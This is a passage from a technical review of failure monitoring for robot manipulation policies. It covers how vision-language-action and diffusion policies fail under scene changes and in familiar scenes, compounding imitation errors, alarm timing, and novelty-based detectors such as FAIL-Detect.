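| OpenVLA-OFT | 88.7 | 93.3 | 75.8 | 79.5 | 74.2 | 31.9 | 56.4 | 69.6 |
| X-VLA | 88.2 | 96.0 | 62.7 | 75.7 | 71.8 | 89.7 | 23.4 | 71.4 |
| ABot-M0 | 94.9 | 94.1 | 90.2 | 83.9 | 79.1 | 60.8 | 65.7 | 80.0 |
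| π0.5 | 96.9 | 94.6 | 89.7 | 85.6 | 85.7 | 77.5 | 75.4 | 85.7 |

Except for OpenVLA, these policies usually succeed despite a new background or lighting. They fail more often when the camera moves, which changes how positions in the image correspond to positions on the table. *RoboSeed* notes that the categories also differ in difficulty, so the columns don't show that one kind of change is inherently harder than another.

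A second camera on the robot's wrist helps explain the tolerance for lighting changes. When Fei and colleagues replaced the outer camera's image with a black frame, which is about as unfamiliar as an image can be, three policies with a wrist camera still succeeded in 43 to 67 percent of attempts. With both images black, success fell almost to zero. When the outer camera moves, removing the wrist camera cuts OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 56.4 percent to 10.4 percent.

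Layout changes closely resemble the two-feature example. Fei and colleagues either added irrelevant objects to the table or moved the object the robot had to pick up. The extra objects hardly affected several policies, but moving the target caused a large drop in success. They concluded that the policies had partly memorised where things usually are. Adding an object can change much more of the image than moving a bowl slightly, even though moving the bowl is what makes the grasp fail.

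Different policies tolerate different changes. *What Visual Representations Do World Action Models Need?* (2026) tests a world action model, a policy built on a network that learned to predict video. It succeeded in 94.3 percent of attempts under new lighting but only 62.0 percent with a new background. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a policy that succeeded in 88.1 percent of attempts with noisy images but only 9.8 percent with a moved camera. Two changes together can also lower success more than their separate effects would suggest, as Fei and colleagues found when they tested OpenVLA-OFT.

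The strength of a change matters as much as its type. In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven policies under 22 disturbances at three strengths, in 93,800 rollouts. π0.5 kept 67 percent of its normal success rate under mild motion blur, 36 percent under medium blur and 0.5 percent at full strength, while TBD-VLA kept about 68 percent at all three strengths. On average, the policies kept 33 percent of their normal success rate when part of the camera's view was blocked, the most harmful disturbance, and 78 percent when an extra object was on the table, the least harmful. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* also reports that blocking part of the view cut OpenVLA's success rate from 57 percent to 17 percent.

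Some of the disturbances in *LIBERO-MOR* aren't visual. A delay in carrying out commands cut the policies' success rate to 48 percent of its normal level, although the first image of such a rollout looks ordinary.

### Do better policies make novelty alarms less useful?

If a shift detector flags every changed scene and no unchanged ones, the share of its alarms that correctly predict failure equals the policy's failure rate in changed scenes. This share falls as policies learn to handle more changes, even though the detector still finds every change.

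In *Is Success All You Need?*, Higham, Izzo and colleagues (2026) ran three newer policies on the ten LIBERO-Spatial tasks used in *VLA-Scope*, with the changes from LIBERO-Plus. Their results for the seven types of change add up to 4,419 rollouts per policy. One of the three policies is VLANeXt, an open-source VLA from 2026.

| Policy | Failure rate, unchanged scenes | Failures in changed scenes | Share of alarms that are right | Successes stopped per failure caught |
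|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 2.2% | 1,507 | 34% | 1.9 |
| VLANeXt | 0.8% | 876 | 20% | 4.0 |
| π0.5 | 1.2% | 485 | 11% | 8.1 |

For the original OpenVLA in *VLA-Scope*, 46 percent of the same perfect detector's alarms would be correct, and it would stop 1.2 successful runs for every failure. The comparison is loose because the two experiments sampled the changes differently. On the full LIBERO-Plus benchmark, OpenVLA fails 84 percent of the time, so even a crude novelty alarm would usually be correct.

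The average also hides large differences between types of change. With new lighting, π0.5 failed in only 8 of 584 rollouts, so a detector would stop 72 successes for each failure it caught. With a moved camera, it would stop about two successes for each failure.

Still, failure is more likely in an unfamiliar scene. π0.5 failed 1.2 percent of the time in unchanged scenes and 11 percent of the time in changed ones. If the two kinds of scene were equally common, a detector that flagged all the changed scenes and no others would catch about 90 percent of the failures, but most of its alarms would be false.

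Seligmann and colleagues tested this directly with a real detector instead of a perfect one. They applied their Mahalanobis score to X-VLA and π0.5 on LIBERO-Plus and measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises what share of alarms are correct as the threshold varies. The average was 0.87 for X-VLA and 0.64 for π0.5. Part of this drop is probably due to π0.5 failing less often, since an uninformative score gets an area equal to the failure rate. Their other score, which compares successive action chunks, also fell, from 0.96 to 0.75. These results show that alarms are less reliable for the policy that fails less often, but not that novelty loses much more reliability than other signals.

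How a policy improves also affects the number of false alarms. *ZimaBlue* (2026) presents a world action model that scored 86.7 percent on LIBERO-Plus without training on the benchmark's changes, but only 58.1 percent when the camera moved. Training on the benchmark's own examples raised the camera score to 95.4 percent. This improvement needn't cause more false alarms, because the new camera positions are now in the training data and a recalculated novelty score should be low for them.

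False alarms increase when a policy can handle scenes missing from the data used to compute the score. Seligmann and colleagues compare each observation only with the demonstrations used for fine-tuning, but large policies have already learned from much more data before that stage. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do World Action Models Generalize Better than VLAs?*, attribute π0.5's robustness largely to varied training data, including web images and recordings from many kinds of robot. A kitchen can differ greatly from the fine-tuning demonstrations and still resemble something in the earlier training data.

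The training method can also change how well a policy handles unfamiliar scenes. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *EqC*, kept the architecture of π0 but trained it with a different objective for generating actions. Their version succeeded 61.7 percent of the time under camera changes, compared with 15.8 percent for the ordinary π0 in an earlier test by Fei and colleagues. A novelty score based on pixels would be the same for both versions, but an alarm raised on every run with a moved camera would correctly predict failure 84 percent of the time for the ordinary π0 and 38 percent of the time for the *EqC* version.

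Unfamiliar scenes remain a problem despite progress on LIBERO-Plus. The recent world action model in *ResWAM* (2026) succeeds in 98.3 percent of attempts with a new background and 97.7 percent with new lighting, so a novelty alarm would have very few failures to detect there. The disturbances in *LIBERO-MOR* are harsher. All seven policies succeeded in 79 to 97 percent of undisturbed rollouts, but in only 40 to 63 percent of disturbed ones. π0.5 failed in 37 percent of the disturbed rollouts, so an alarm for every disturbance would correctly predict failure about three times as often as in the LIBERO-Spatial test.

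Success or failure is also a coarse measure of whether an alarm was warranted. Higham and colleagues examined how the robot moved in successful rollouts. When the camera was moved, π0.5's successful rollouts took 22.5 percent longer than usual and involved 37.8 percent more opening and closing of the gripper. In one of them, the robot dropped the bowl and picked it up again. An alarm in that rollout would count as false because the bowl ended up on the plate. VLANeXt succeeded about as often under the same change, 68.0 percent of the time compared with 69.7 percent for π0.5, but its successful rollouts took only 4.2 percent longer than usual.

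## Why do policies fail in scenes they know?

Learned policies also fail when nothing about the scene has changed since training. The table shows how often this happened in tests from 2025 and 2026. The robomimic figures and the first two real-robot figures come from Xu and colleagues, and the LIBERO-Spatial figures come from *Outcome-Conditioned End-Effector Geometry Across Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026). For *Spa-Bench*, Tien-Smith, Pidden and Potamias (2026) recorded their demonstrations and ran tests in the same windowless room, with fixed lighting and cameras. Zhang and colleagues, who developed *EqC*, tested Galaxea G0.5, a VLA from 2026, with objects in random positions.

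| Policy and task | Setting | Rollouts | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow-matching policy, Can (moving a drinks can to a bin) | simulation | 1,000 | 2% |
| Flow-matching policy, Square | simulation | 1,000 | 10% |
| Flow-matching policy, Transport (passing a hammer between two arms) | simulation | 1,000 | 15% |
| Flow-matching policy, Tool Hang (assembling a frame) | simulation | 1,000 | 23% |
| UniVLA, LIBERO-Spatial | simulation | 600 | 4% |
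| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Spatial | simulation | 600 | 24% |
| Flow-matching policy, folding a towel | real robot | 50 | 4% |
| Diffusion policy, cleaning up a spill | real robot | 50 | 18% |
| Three VLAs, six Spa-Bench tasks | real robot | 120 each | 26.7–32.5% |
| Galaxea G0.5, folding a towel | real robot | 20 | 20% |
| Galaxea G0.5, sweeping up debris | real robot | 20 | 35% |
| Galaxea G0.5, putting a flower in a vase | real robot | 20 | 55% |

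The tasks differ in difficulty, and the real-robot samples are small. Eleven failures in 20 attempts are consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from 34 to 74 percent. Failure rates also depend on the test set-up. OpenVLA-OFT failed in 33 percent of 600 LIBERO-Spatial rollouts in the study that also tested OpenVLA and UniVLA, but in only 2.2 percent in the test by Higham and colleagues. Still, an alarm that sounds only in changed scenes would miss every failure in the table.

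### An unlucky sample

A diffusion or flow-matching policy starts from random noise, so it can produce a good or bad chunk from the same observation. A policy that replans every eight steps draws about 19 chunks over the length of an average Square demonstration. If each chunk independently has a 1 percent chance of ruining the attempt, 17 percent of rollouts will contain at least one bad chunk.

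*Understanding the Impact of Geometric Foundation Models on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes running the same simulated kitchen scenes ten times, varying only the policy's noise. The average success rate still changed by 2 to 3 percent, so some scenes must have switched between success and failure.

Choosing the noise more carefully can prevent many failures. In *You've Got a Golden Ticket*, Patil, Biza and colleagues (2026) left the trained policies unchanged and searched for a single noise vector to use every time the policy replans. This worked better than fresh random noise on 46 of 51 tasks. In *Boltz-Flow* (2026), a learned model picks the starting noise to suit the observation. This raised the success rate of an unchanged π0.5 from 94.65 to 98.10 percent, eliminating almost two thirds of the failures. Some of those failures may not have been caused by an unlucky draw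 of noise, because a fixed or learned noise source can also steer the policy towards a better strategy.

In other cases the policy makes the same mistake with almost any noise. Gökmen, Topcu and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies by Steering Them*, tested policies on tasks that combined familiar objects and movements in new ways. In many failures, nearly every noise sample sent the arm to the same wrong object, often one the policy associated with a training scene. These tasks were new, so the failures don't belong in the table above, but they show that a policy can fail even when its samples agree.

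### What the camera doesn't show

Many failures begin when the robot touches something. *PACE-Bench* (2026) sorts failed rollouts by the stage the robot didn't complete. Of ten failures by π0.5, five were in placing or inserting the object, three were in grasping it, and two were unclear.

The error may come well before the visible failure. In one task in *Human-Robot Copilot for Data-Efficient Imitation Learning* (2026), the robot often dropped a can while carrying it, mainly because it had gripped the can imprecisely. The same could happen in Square if the robot grips the nut slightly off-centre, so that the nut looks secure but slips on the way to the peg.

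The camera may not show such a small error. If an image is 84 pixels wide and covers 50 centimetres of table, each pixel spans about 6 millimetres, so a 2-millimetre error barely changes the picture. A closer or sharper camera helps, but no ordinary image directly shows how slippery the nut is.

Two situations can therefore look the same but need different actions. In *LEAF*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 40 simulated tasks around such hidden problems. In one, a key turns only counterclockwise, although nothing about the lock shows it. They call these problems traps because repeating the same action won't solve them, whereas a second try can fix a simple slip.

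Xie and colleagues fine-tuned four robot policies on successful attempts at two versions of each of these tasks, then tested them on a third version. They left out the long tasks and those with a misaligned camera. The best policy succeeded on its first attempt in 5 of 31 cases. When the trap was a physical property such as friction or weight distribution, no policy succeeded in more than 1 of 12 cases.

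The policies may also have lacked the necessary skills. Xie and colleagues found better evidence that hidden information matters by testing GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, two general-purpose models that controlled the robot through software tools. Most of the models' errors disappeared when the researchers told them the hidden cause.

### What the demonstrations teach

Successful demonstrations can still teach a policy to fail, often because they conflict. When demonstrators approach a T-shaped block from both sides, a diffusion policy may choose left in one chunk of actions and right in the next. Agia warns that such switches can cause collisions. Agia also developed a method to estimate how much each demonstration helps or harms the policy's success rate. Training without the harmful demonstrations improved policies substantially, even though every demonstration had completed the task.

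A policy can also learn to rely on the wrong cue, which De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine called causal confusion in 2019. In their example, a driving policy can see a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The policy learns to brake when the light is on, instead of when a pedestrian steps into the road. This predicts the recorded actions well, but once the policy is driving, the light stays off until the policy brakes. The policy therefore fails when a pedestrian is ahead and the light is off, a view that is in the training data from the moment before the driver reacted.

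A similar problem can keep a robot arm from moving at all. Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, trained policies to pick up a green ball and drop it in a basket. The demonstrators had waited briefly before moving, so the recordings contained many images of an arm at rest, paired with the action "stay still". A diffusion policy trained on them never left its rest position in 96 percent of rollouts. SmolVLA, a small VLA, did the same in 47 percent.

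Cowling then cut the idle starts from the demonstrations and retrained the diffusion policy. In matched comparisons, successes rose from 2 in 40 rollouts to 34 in 70. The test room was dimmer than the room in the recordings, which explains part of the problem. But under brighter light, the policy trained on the original recordings still failed to start in 34 of 50 rollouts.

A policy can also get stuck later in the task. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) lists repetition loops as one of four types of failure. If the gripper closes beside the nut and the arm returns to where it was, a policy that uses only the latest images may try the same grasp again because it has no record of the last attempt. In *Failing Forward* (2026), the robot attempted no action in 96 of 424 failed attempts.

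### Rare cases within the training data

A scene can lie within the range of the demonstrations and still have few examples close to it. *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (2026) reports that success fell sharply as objects appeared over a wider part of the workspace. A novelty score is more likely to predict failure in such sparsely covered scenes, because it can measure how far the current case is from the nearest examples.

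Cowling tested this idea using the ball's actual position. For each of ten test positions, he measured the distance to the nearest ball position in the training data and compared it with the success rate. With 12 demonstrations, policies tended to do worse at positions farther from the training data (a rank correlation of −0.53). With 200 demonstrations, every test position had a training example within 11 millimetres, and the correlation was +0.15.

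Distance therefore stopped being useful once the demonstrations covered the table well, even though failures continued. But ten positions are too few to be sure, and they also differ in other ways. At the hardest position, for example, part of the ball was outside the camera's view.

### Which failures could a novelty score catch?

A score based only on the current observation gives the same value to every rollout with that observation. If 17 of 100 rollouts with the same observation fail, the score can't identify those 17, however accurately it measures how common the observation is. The chance of failure given an observation is a different quantity from the probability of the observation.

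Some failures do become visible afterwards. The table shows what a score could detect in principle.

| Cause | Before the mistake | After the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Unlucky sample | No, good and bad samples follow the same view | Yes, if the arm or object ends up somewhere unusual |
| Contact slip | No, if the camera can't show the poor grip | Yes, once the object has visibly moved or dropped |
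| Hidden property | No, the situations look alike | Yes, if something jams in an unusual position |
| Conflicting demonstrations | No, if each route is common | Yes, if the arm ends up between the routes |
| Spurious cue | No, if the demonstrations contain the same view | Yes, if the wrong action changes the scene enough |
| Rare case | Possibly, if it differs from the common cases | Often |
| Arm never starts | No | No, each image looks like the start of a demonstration |

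In Agia's tests on a simulated box-closing task, the policy succeeded 91 percent of the time under training conditions. A novelty score computed from the policy's own image features flagged only 25 percent of the failures. Scores computed from two general image networks, CLIP and ResNet, flagged all of the failures and wrongly flagged 5 percent of the successes.

These failures had therefore become visible, but whether the monitor could detect them depended on its features. The general networks also raised alarms late, after 16 to 18 seconds on average, compared with about 7 seconds for a monitor that checked the policy's actions. When the scene changed, all three novelty scores flagged every successful rollout.

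Römer and colleagues see more value in novelty, arguing that real failures coincide with a run of unfamiliar observations and uncertain actions. Their monitor raises an alarm only when it detects both, which reduces false alarms in new but harmless scenes. But it misses a failure in which the arm never starts moving and every image looks familiar, because it detects no novelty.

### Would a better model or a longer history help?

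One could reply that crude scores cause these limits, and that a richer model of the training data would reveal more. Xu and colleagues found some support for this on Square under training conditions. A score based on distance to clusters of training observations classified most rollouts as successes, including many that failed. A neural network that estimated each observation's probability separated successes from failures better.

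However, the monitor's score jumped only as the nut slipped, so it was better at recognising a visible failure, not at detecting the poor grip beforehand. Xu and colleagues suggest adding sound or touch, which might reveal a slip earlier. Either would give the monitor information that the camera doesn't record and that a richer model of the same images couldn't recover.

A longer history gives the monitor more information, especially when the robot is stuck. One image of an arm at rest is normal, but 20 seconds of such images would be unusual if the demonstrators always started within a few seconds. To detect this, the monitor has to evaluate the sequence as a whole. Römer and colleagues instead add up the novelty scores of recent observations, so ten familiar images give the same low total whether the arm is about to start or has been still for half a minute.

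History can also reveal a hidden property after the robot has touched something. If the key doesn't turn clockwise, the failed attempt is evidence that it may turn the other way. In the tests by Xie and colleagues, general-purpose models with a memory of their failed attempts did better than models without one. But this information is available only after the first mistake. History also can't reveal an unlucky sample, because it ends before the policy draws the random noise for its next actions. To catch that error before the arm moves, a monitor has to examine the proposed actions.

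Longer histories also need much more data. Suppose people doing a task choose ten times between two equally common movements. That gives 1,024 possible sequences, and 200 demonstrations can cover at most 200 of them. At least 80 percent of new successful rollouts would follow a sequence the monitor had never seen, even though every movement in it was familiar. A monitor that treated each new sequence as a warning would stop most of the robot's successful attempts. Xu and colleagues computed their scores from only the two latest observations, partly to avoid fitting the training histories too closely.

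## Does the unfamiliar observation come before or after the mistake?

When a policy fails in a familiar scene, the camera often shows nothing unusual until something has gone wrong. The theory of imitation learning gives a general reason for this. A policy that starts in conditions like those of its demonstrations makes its first error in a familiar situation, and that error then leads to unfamiliar ones. A novelty alarm after the error can still be useful if it leaves enough time to prevent the failure, so the delay between error and alarm matters as well as their order.

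### How one error leads to more

*An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes a policy that learned to steer a car in a video game from recordings of a person driving. It predicted the person's steering accurately, even on recordings held back from training, but failed three or four times per lap. Sooner or later it steered a little differently from the person, and the car left the centre of the road. The recordings rarely showed the view from there, so the policy made further errors and often drove off the road. More recordings of good driving didn't solve the problem. The failures almost disappeared with DAgger, a training method in which a teacher supplies the right steering for situations the policy itself has got into.

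*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the total loss from such errors can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose a task has T steps, and each step has a loss of 0 if it goes well and 1 if it doesn't. Let εₜ be the probability that the policy picks a different action from the demonstrator at step t, in a situation the demonstrator would have reached. These probabilities average ε, so they add up to Tε.

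Until its first error, the policy has done exactly what the demonstrator would have done, so it is still in one of those situations. The chance that the first error comes at step t is therefore at most εₜ. In the worst case, the policy never recovers and pays for that step and all the later ones, T − t + 1 in total. Summing over all the steps gives

extra cost ≤ Σ εₜ (T − t + 1) ≤ T · Tε = T²ε

With ε = 0.001 and T = 200, the limit is 40 lost steps out of 200. If each error affected only the step on which it happened, the expected loss would be 0.2 steps. Doubling the task to 400 steps would raise the limit to 160.

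Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that some tasks reach the limit. This happens if all the errors fall on the first step, because the policy then has a 20 percent chance of losing all 200 steps, for an expected loss of 40 steps. If the errors are spread evenly, about 18 percent of rollouts contain at least one, and the expected loss is about 19 steps.

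The loss is much smaller if mistakes are easy to correct. Ross and colleagues define u as the most that one mistake can add to the total loss if the expert takes over right afterwards. The limit is then uTε, provided that ε is the error rate in the situations the policy itself reaches. If an expert could repair any mistake within ten steps, the limit in the example would be 2 lost steps instead of 40.

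In the first calculation, the policy always makes its first error in a situation that the demonstrator would also have reached, so any unfamiliarity the policy causes must come later. This follows from the definition of ε, not from an experiment, and it applies only if the rollout starts in training conditions. A novelty score could still be high before the error if demonstrators rarely reach that situation.

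### When every action is slightly wrong

This argument treats an action as either right or wrong. Foster and colleagues showed in 2024 that a longer task need not make this kind of imitation worse if training uses a suitable loss. But Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie argue in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) that both results assume a policy can learn to choose exactly the demonstrator's action. That is possible for a choice between left and right, but not for a joint angle, which can take any value in a range. A policy that learns a simple curve from n exact examples can get within about 1/n of the right value, but it will almost never match it exactly.

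A policy with continuous actions is therefore slightly wrong at every step, so there is no single first mistake, and what matters is whether the deviations shrink or grow. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that they can grow exponentially, even in a system where disturbances would die out if the robot did nothing. For smooth policies that choose one action at a time, they constructed tasks in which the error during a rollout grows at least in proportion to 1.05ᵀ, where T is the number of steps, up to a ceiling. For 200 steps, 1.05ᵀ is about 17,000.

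The reason is that the demonstrations don't fully show how the robot's surroundings respond to its actions. The proof uses two possible systems with a different expert for each. Each expert's corrections keep its own system steady but would destabilize the other, and the demonstrations aren't enough to determine which system the policy is controlling. In a simulation of such a task, ordinary behavior cloning accumulated large errors. Taking no action caused larger errors at first, but they didn't accumulate, and it ended up doing better than all the learned policies.

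Action chunks can prevent this growth. While the robot carries out a chunk, the policy doesn't react to its own deviations, so it can't amplify them, and in a stable system they fade. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, proved that with long enough chunks, the error during a rollout stays within a constant multiple of the error on the demonstrations, however long the task is. Predicting a chunk but replanning after one action doesn't help. In their tests on robomimic's Tool Hang task, with policies trained on 100 demonstrations, carrying out slightly longer chunks raised the success rate sharply, while the number of actions predicted mattered much less.

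The proof requires a stable system. A robot arm usually meets this condition if the policy outputs target positions and a fast controller keeps the arm close to them. For unstable systems, Zhang and colleagues recommend adding noise to the demonstrator's movements in some recordings, so that the policy also learns to correct small deviations. This would also make those deviations familiar, so a novelty score computed from the same recordings should no longer react to them.

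### Unfamiliarity that comes first

In theory, the unfamiliar observation can come before the mistake if the policy didn't cause it. If somebody has bumped the camera or put a new object on the table, the first image is already unfamiliar, so the shift detector in *VLA-Scope* could raise its flag before the arm moves. An alarm that early leaves the most time to respond, but it can't show whether or when the policy will make an error. The novelty score may also stay high for the whole rollout, as it would with a moved camera, so it doesn't mark when the attempt starts to go wrong.

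When a policy drifts, the mistake comes before the unfamiliar observation. The observations are familiar at first and become unusual as the deviation grows. *AEGIS* (2026) describes failures in long tasks as slow spirals of this kind. A novelty score then rises only after something has gone wrong, but this may happen while the robot can still correct it.

The warning comes even later after a poor grasp. In the Square rollouts, the novelty scores jumped only when the gripper lost the nut. *ActProbe* (2026) reports that the action chunks can give a warning before a failure is visible, which a score based only on the camera image can't do.

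### How much time an alarm leaves

The faster a deviation grows, the less warning a monitor can give after the deviation becomes visible. Suppose the gripper is 0.1 millimetres off course, the deviation grows by 5 percent per step, and the grasp fails at 10 millimetres. The deviation reaches 6 millimetres after 84 steps, which is about one pixel in the earlier low-resolution camera example, and 10 millimetres after 94 steps. At 20 steps per second, the monitor has half a second between the deviation becoming visible and the grasp failing. If the deviation grew by only 1 percent per step, the last 4 millimetres would take about two and a half seconds.

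Even a visible deviation may not count as unfamiliar. The nut's starting position in the Square demonstrations varies by several centimetres along one axis, so a gripper 6 millimetres off along that axis is well within the range of positions in the training data. The monitor would have to measure the gripper's position relative to the nut to detect the deviation.

A dropped object leaves much less time. It falls ten centimetres in 0.14 seconds, which is less than three steps, so it may land before the policy replans.

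If the robot can pick up what it dropped, the deadline for an alarm is the last step at which a new attempt could still finish in time. Suppose the robot drops the nut at step 90 of a Square rollout with a limit of 400 steps, and the nut stays within reach. A new attempt takes about 151 steps, the average length of a demonstration, so the robot can start again as late as step 249. An alarm at the moment of the drop then has a lead time of 159 steps, or about eight seconds, whereas it would have none if the robot had dropped a glass and broken it.

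Detection time, which Agia and others report, measures how early the alarm came, but not whether anyone could still have prevented the failure.

### Measuring the last useful moment

In *PREFAIL*, Shangguan, Chitale and colleagues (2026) measured that deadline directly. Their robot arm carries an object on a flat tray at the highest speed its joints allow, with only friction holding the object in place. A rollout fails if the object falls off. For each failed rollout, they looked for the last moment when an emergency stop would have kept the object on the tray.

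They found the last moment when a stop would still prevent the fall by replaying the rollout with a stop halfway to the fall. If the object stayed on, they tried a later stop, and if it fell, they tried an earlier one, halving the interval each time. They did this in simulation and on a real arm, where somebody had to reset the scene after every replay. The method assumes that if one stop is too late, any later stop will be too. That may not always be true, because a sudden stop during a fast movement can itself throw the object off.

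Shangguan and colleagues then trained a monitor on these deadlines. It tracks how far the object has moved relative to the tray in two camera views, and combines this with the images, the arm's movements and its own recent risk estimates. They compared it with five novelty-type scores from Xu and colleagues' framework, each in two versions. The data consisted of 5,775 simulated and 254 real trajectories, with separate training and test sets.

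Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and an alarm after the deadline counts as incorrect. The timeliness ratio is the time of a correct alarm divided by the time of the deadline, so a ratio of 0.2 means the alarm came a fifth of the way to the deadline.

| Monitor | Setting | Precision | Share of failures caught | Timeliness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty scores | simulation | 0.369–0.389 | 1.000 | 0.082–0.267 |
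| Relative-motion monitor | simulation | 0.967–0.995 | 0.995 | 0.923–0.964 |
| Novelty scores | real arm | 0.478–0.507 | 1.000 | 0.195–0.303 |
| Relative-motion monitor | real arm | 0.900–0.944 | 0.978–0.985 | 0.910–0.932 |

The novelty scores raised alarms early, but they did so in every rollout, including all the successful ones, so their timing is not evidence of a coming failure. A monitor that always raises an alarm at the first step would also catch every failure before the deadline.

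The more useful signal, relative motion, came after the mistake but before the failure. When the object starts to slide, the arm has already moved too fast for friction to hold it, but stopping the arm can still keep the object on the tray. When Shangguan and colleagues removed the relative-motion measurement in simulation, precision fell from 0.995 to 0.812 and the timeliness ratio from 0.923 to 0.596. Removing the images but keeping the relative motion reduced precision only to 0.973.

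The comparison favours their monitor, because it was trained on labelled failures, whereas the scores from Xu and colleagues need only successful rollouts. The comparison also concerns a physical slip. In simulation, the arm followed randomised waypoints, so the results don't show how quickly a learned policy's own errors build up.

A high timeliness ratio also means a short warning. Shangguan and colleagues prefer late alarms because an early stop wastes time on a production line. In one of their real rollouts, the object would have fallen after 0.86 seconds. An alarm 93 percent of the way to the deadline in such a rollout would leave at most 0.06 seconds, or about two camera frames, which is too short for a human to respond.

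Their robot instead slowed down as its estimated risk rose, before the risk reached the alarm threshold. It completed that movement in 1.3 seconds, when the plan was 1.2 seconds. Moving slowly from the start would have taken at least 1.8 seconds. A robot that responds gradually can therefore act on weak evidence that wouldn't justify a full stop.

If a late alarm could lead to injury or expensive damage, more false alarms may be acceptable. For such cases, Römer and colleagues suggest having their monitor sound an alarm when either the observation or the actions look suspicious. This gives faster but less reliable warnings than requiring both.

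### Warnings that look early in hindsight

A score can rise reliably before known failures and still predict new ones poorly. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren ran OpenVLA on five simulated tasks from LIBERO-10, a set of longer tasks. They covered part of every image with a black rectangle, which cut OpenVLA's success rate from 57 to 17 percent. The unfamiliar observation came before any mistake, but it was present throughout each rollout, so it couldn't show when the rollout was about to fail.

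Mahato and Ren looked for the moment of the mistake in the policy's internal activations. For each failed rollout, software recorded the first time the robot grasped the wrong object, dropped something or stopped making progress. If it detected none of these, it recorded the time limit instead. They then trained a logistic regression to distinguish activations shortly before the recorded time from other activations.

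The best version had an AUROC of 0.972 on failed rollouts with the black rectangle. Unlike the AUROCs in earlier sections, this one measures how well the last 15 steps before a failure can be distinguished from earlier steps of failed rollouts, so it doesn't show that the monitor can predict which rollouts will fail. A measure of how much the policy's actions changed when the image shifted slightly had an AUROC of 0.496, no better than chance.

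The training and test rollouts also shared the same tasks, starting positions and random seed. Suppose the robot knocks over a cup at step 180 in a training rollout, and a test rollout starts from the same position and fails in much the same way. The regression could score well by recognising the arm's position at about step 170, without having learned anything general about failure. Mahato and Ren therefore describe their result as separability in hindsight, not prediction. A test of prediction would need new starting positions and seeds.

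They also applied the regression, without retraining it, to rollouts in which the camera image shifted. The AUROC fell to 0.689, which is still above chance, so the monitor probably wasn't responding only to the black rectangle. It may have detected poor image quality in general or how far the task had progressed, since the starting positions and seed were still the same.

The monitor gave an average of 3.32 warnings per rollout on the same unchanged-image rollouts used to set its threshold. If the warnings were spread at random, about 96 percent of these rollouts would contain at least one. Some of the warnings may have been correct, because OpenVLA also fails in many rollouts with unchanged images. The robot replaced its planned action with a dummy action during each warning, so the warnings could have changed what happened next.

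Frequent warnings can also make the lead time look longer than it is. In another test with the black rectangle and the same dummy actions, the monitor gave about ten warnings per rollout, with a reported lead time of 182 steps. But the regression had learned to recognise only the last 20 steps before a failure. A warning 182 steps ahead may be a false alarm in a rollout that later failed for another reason.

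Elapsed time can be similarly misleading. *EgoOddball* (2026) cites the RESCUE experiment, in which a count of action chunks had an AUROC of 1.000. In that experiment, controlling for early exposure lowered a progress monitor's score from 0.979 to 0.637. To limit this effect, *EgoOddball* compares alarms over a common observation window, so that a failed rollout gains no advantage from lasting longer.

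Training labels can also depend on time. Liu and colleagues label every step of a successful rollout 0, while the labels in a failed rollout rise steadily from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. This avoids having to decide when the failure began, but the labels don't account for the deadline. If a nut drops at step 90 and the rollout runs to step 400, the label at the drop is only 0.23. Shangguan and colleagues instead tie their labels to the deadline, setting the risk to 0.5 at the last point where stopping is useful and to 1 when the object falls.

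Acting on a warning and checking whether the result improves tests more directly whether the warning came early enough to help. *AEGIS* does this with a small monitor that reads a policy's activations and hands control to a stronger policy when the risk of failure is high. The monitor raises the alarm within the first 30 percent of the rollout. In a test with 700 episodes, switching policies rescued 10.1 percent of the episodes that the weaker policy would have failed on its own.

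In those episodes, the warning came early enough. In the others, the monitor may have missed the problem, the warning may have come too late, or the stronger policy may have been unable to do the task. The replay method from *PREFAIL* could help distinguish these explanations in simulation. Researchers could replay the same failed rollout and hand over control at earlier and earlier steps until the stronger policy succeeds.

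## Can failure be detected after training on successes alone?

Shangguan and colleagues trained their monitor on labelled failures, which many robot projects don't have. Xu and colleagues tested whether a monitor can work without them. Their framework, FAIL-Detect, trains on successful demonstrations and sets its alarm threshold from successful rollouts. Several later papers use it as a baseline.

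Failures are scarce partly because good policies produce few of them. The flow-matching policy for the Can task fails 2 percent of the time, so collecting 20 failures would take about 1,000 rollouts. On a real robot, somebody usually has to reset the scene after each rollout. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment in which the robot reset the scene itself and still needed about 2,000 trajectories, or two hours, to train a failure classifier. Failures also vary, so a classifier trained on dropped nuts may not recognise a nut tilted on the peg as a failure.

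FAIL-Detect replaces the missing failures with an assumption. The demonstrations all succeed, so the monitor treats any rollout that departs from them as failing.

FAIL-Detect still needs rollouts that somebody has labelled as successes. For the Square task, Xu and colleagues used 898 of them to set the threshold. At a 90 percent success rate, collecting that many takes about 1,000 rollouts, including about 100 failures that FAIL-Detect doesn't use. On the real robot, the threshold for towel folding came from 30 successes by a policy that failed 4 percent of the time, so collecting them would have produced only about one failure.

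### Nine scores

FAIL-Detect first gives each moment of a rollout a score, which should be low when the rollout resembles the demonstrations. Xu and colleagues compared nine ways of computing this score.

| Score | Input | What makes it high |
|---|---|---|
| PCA-kmeans | observation | The observation is far from every cluster of training observations |
| RND | observation and actions | A trained network fails to match a frozen random one |
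| logpZO | observation | A flow model turns the observation into an unlikely noise vector |
| lopO | observation | The same flow model gives the observation a low probability |
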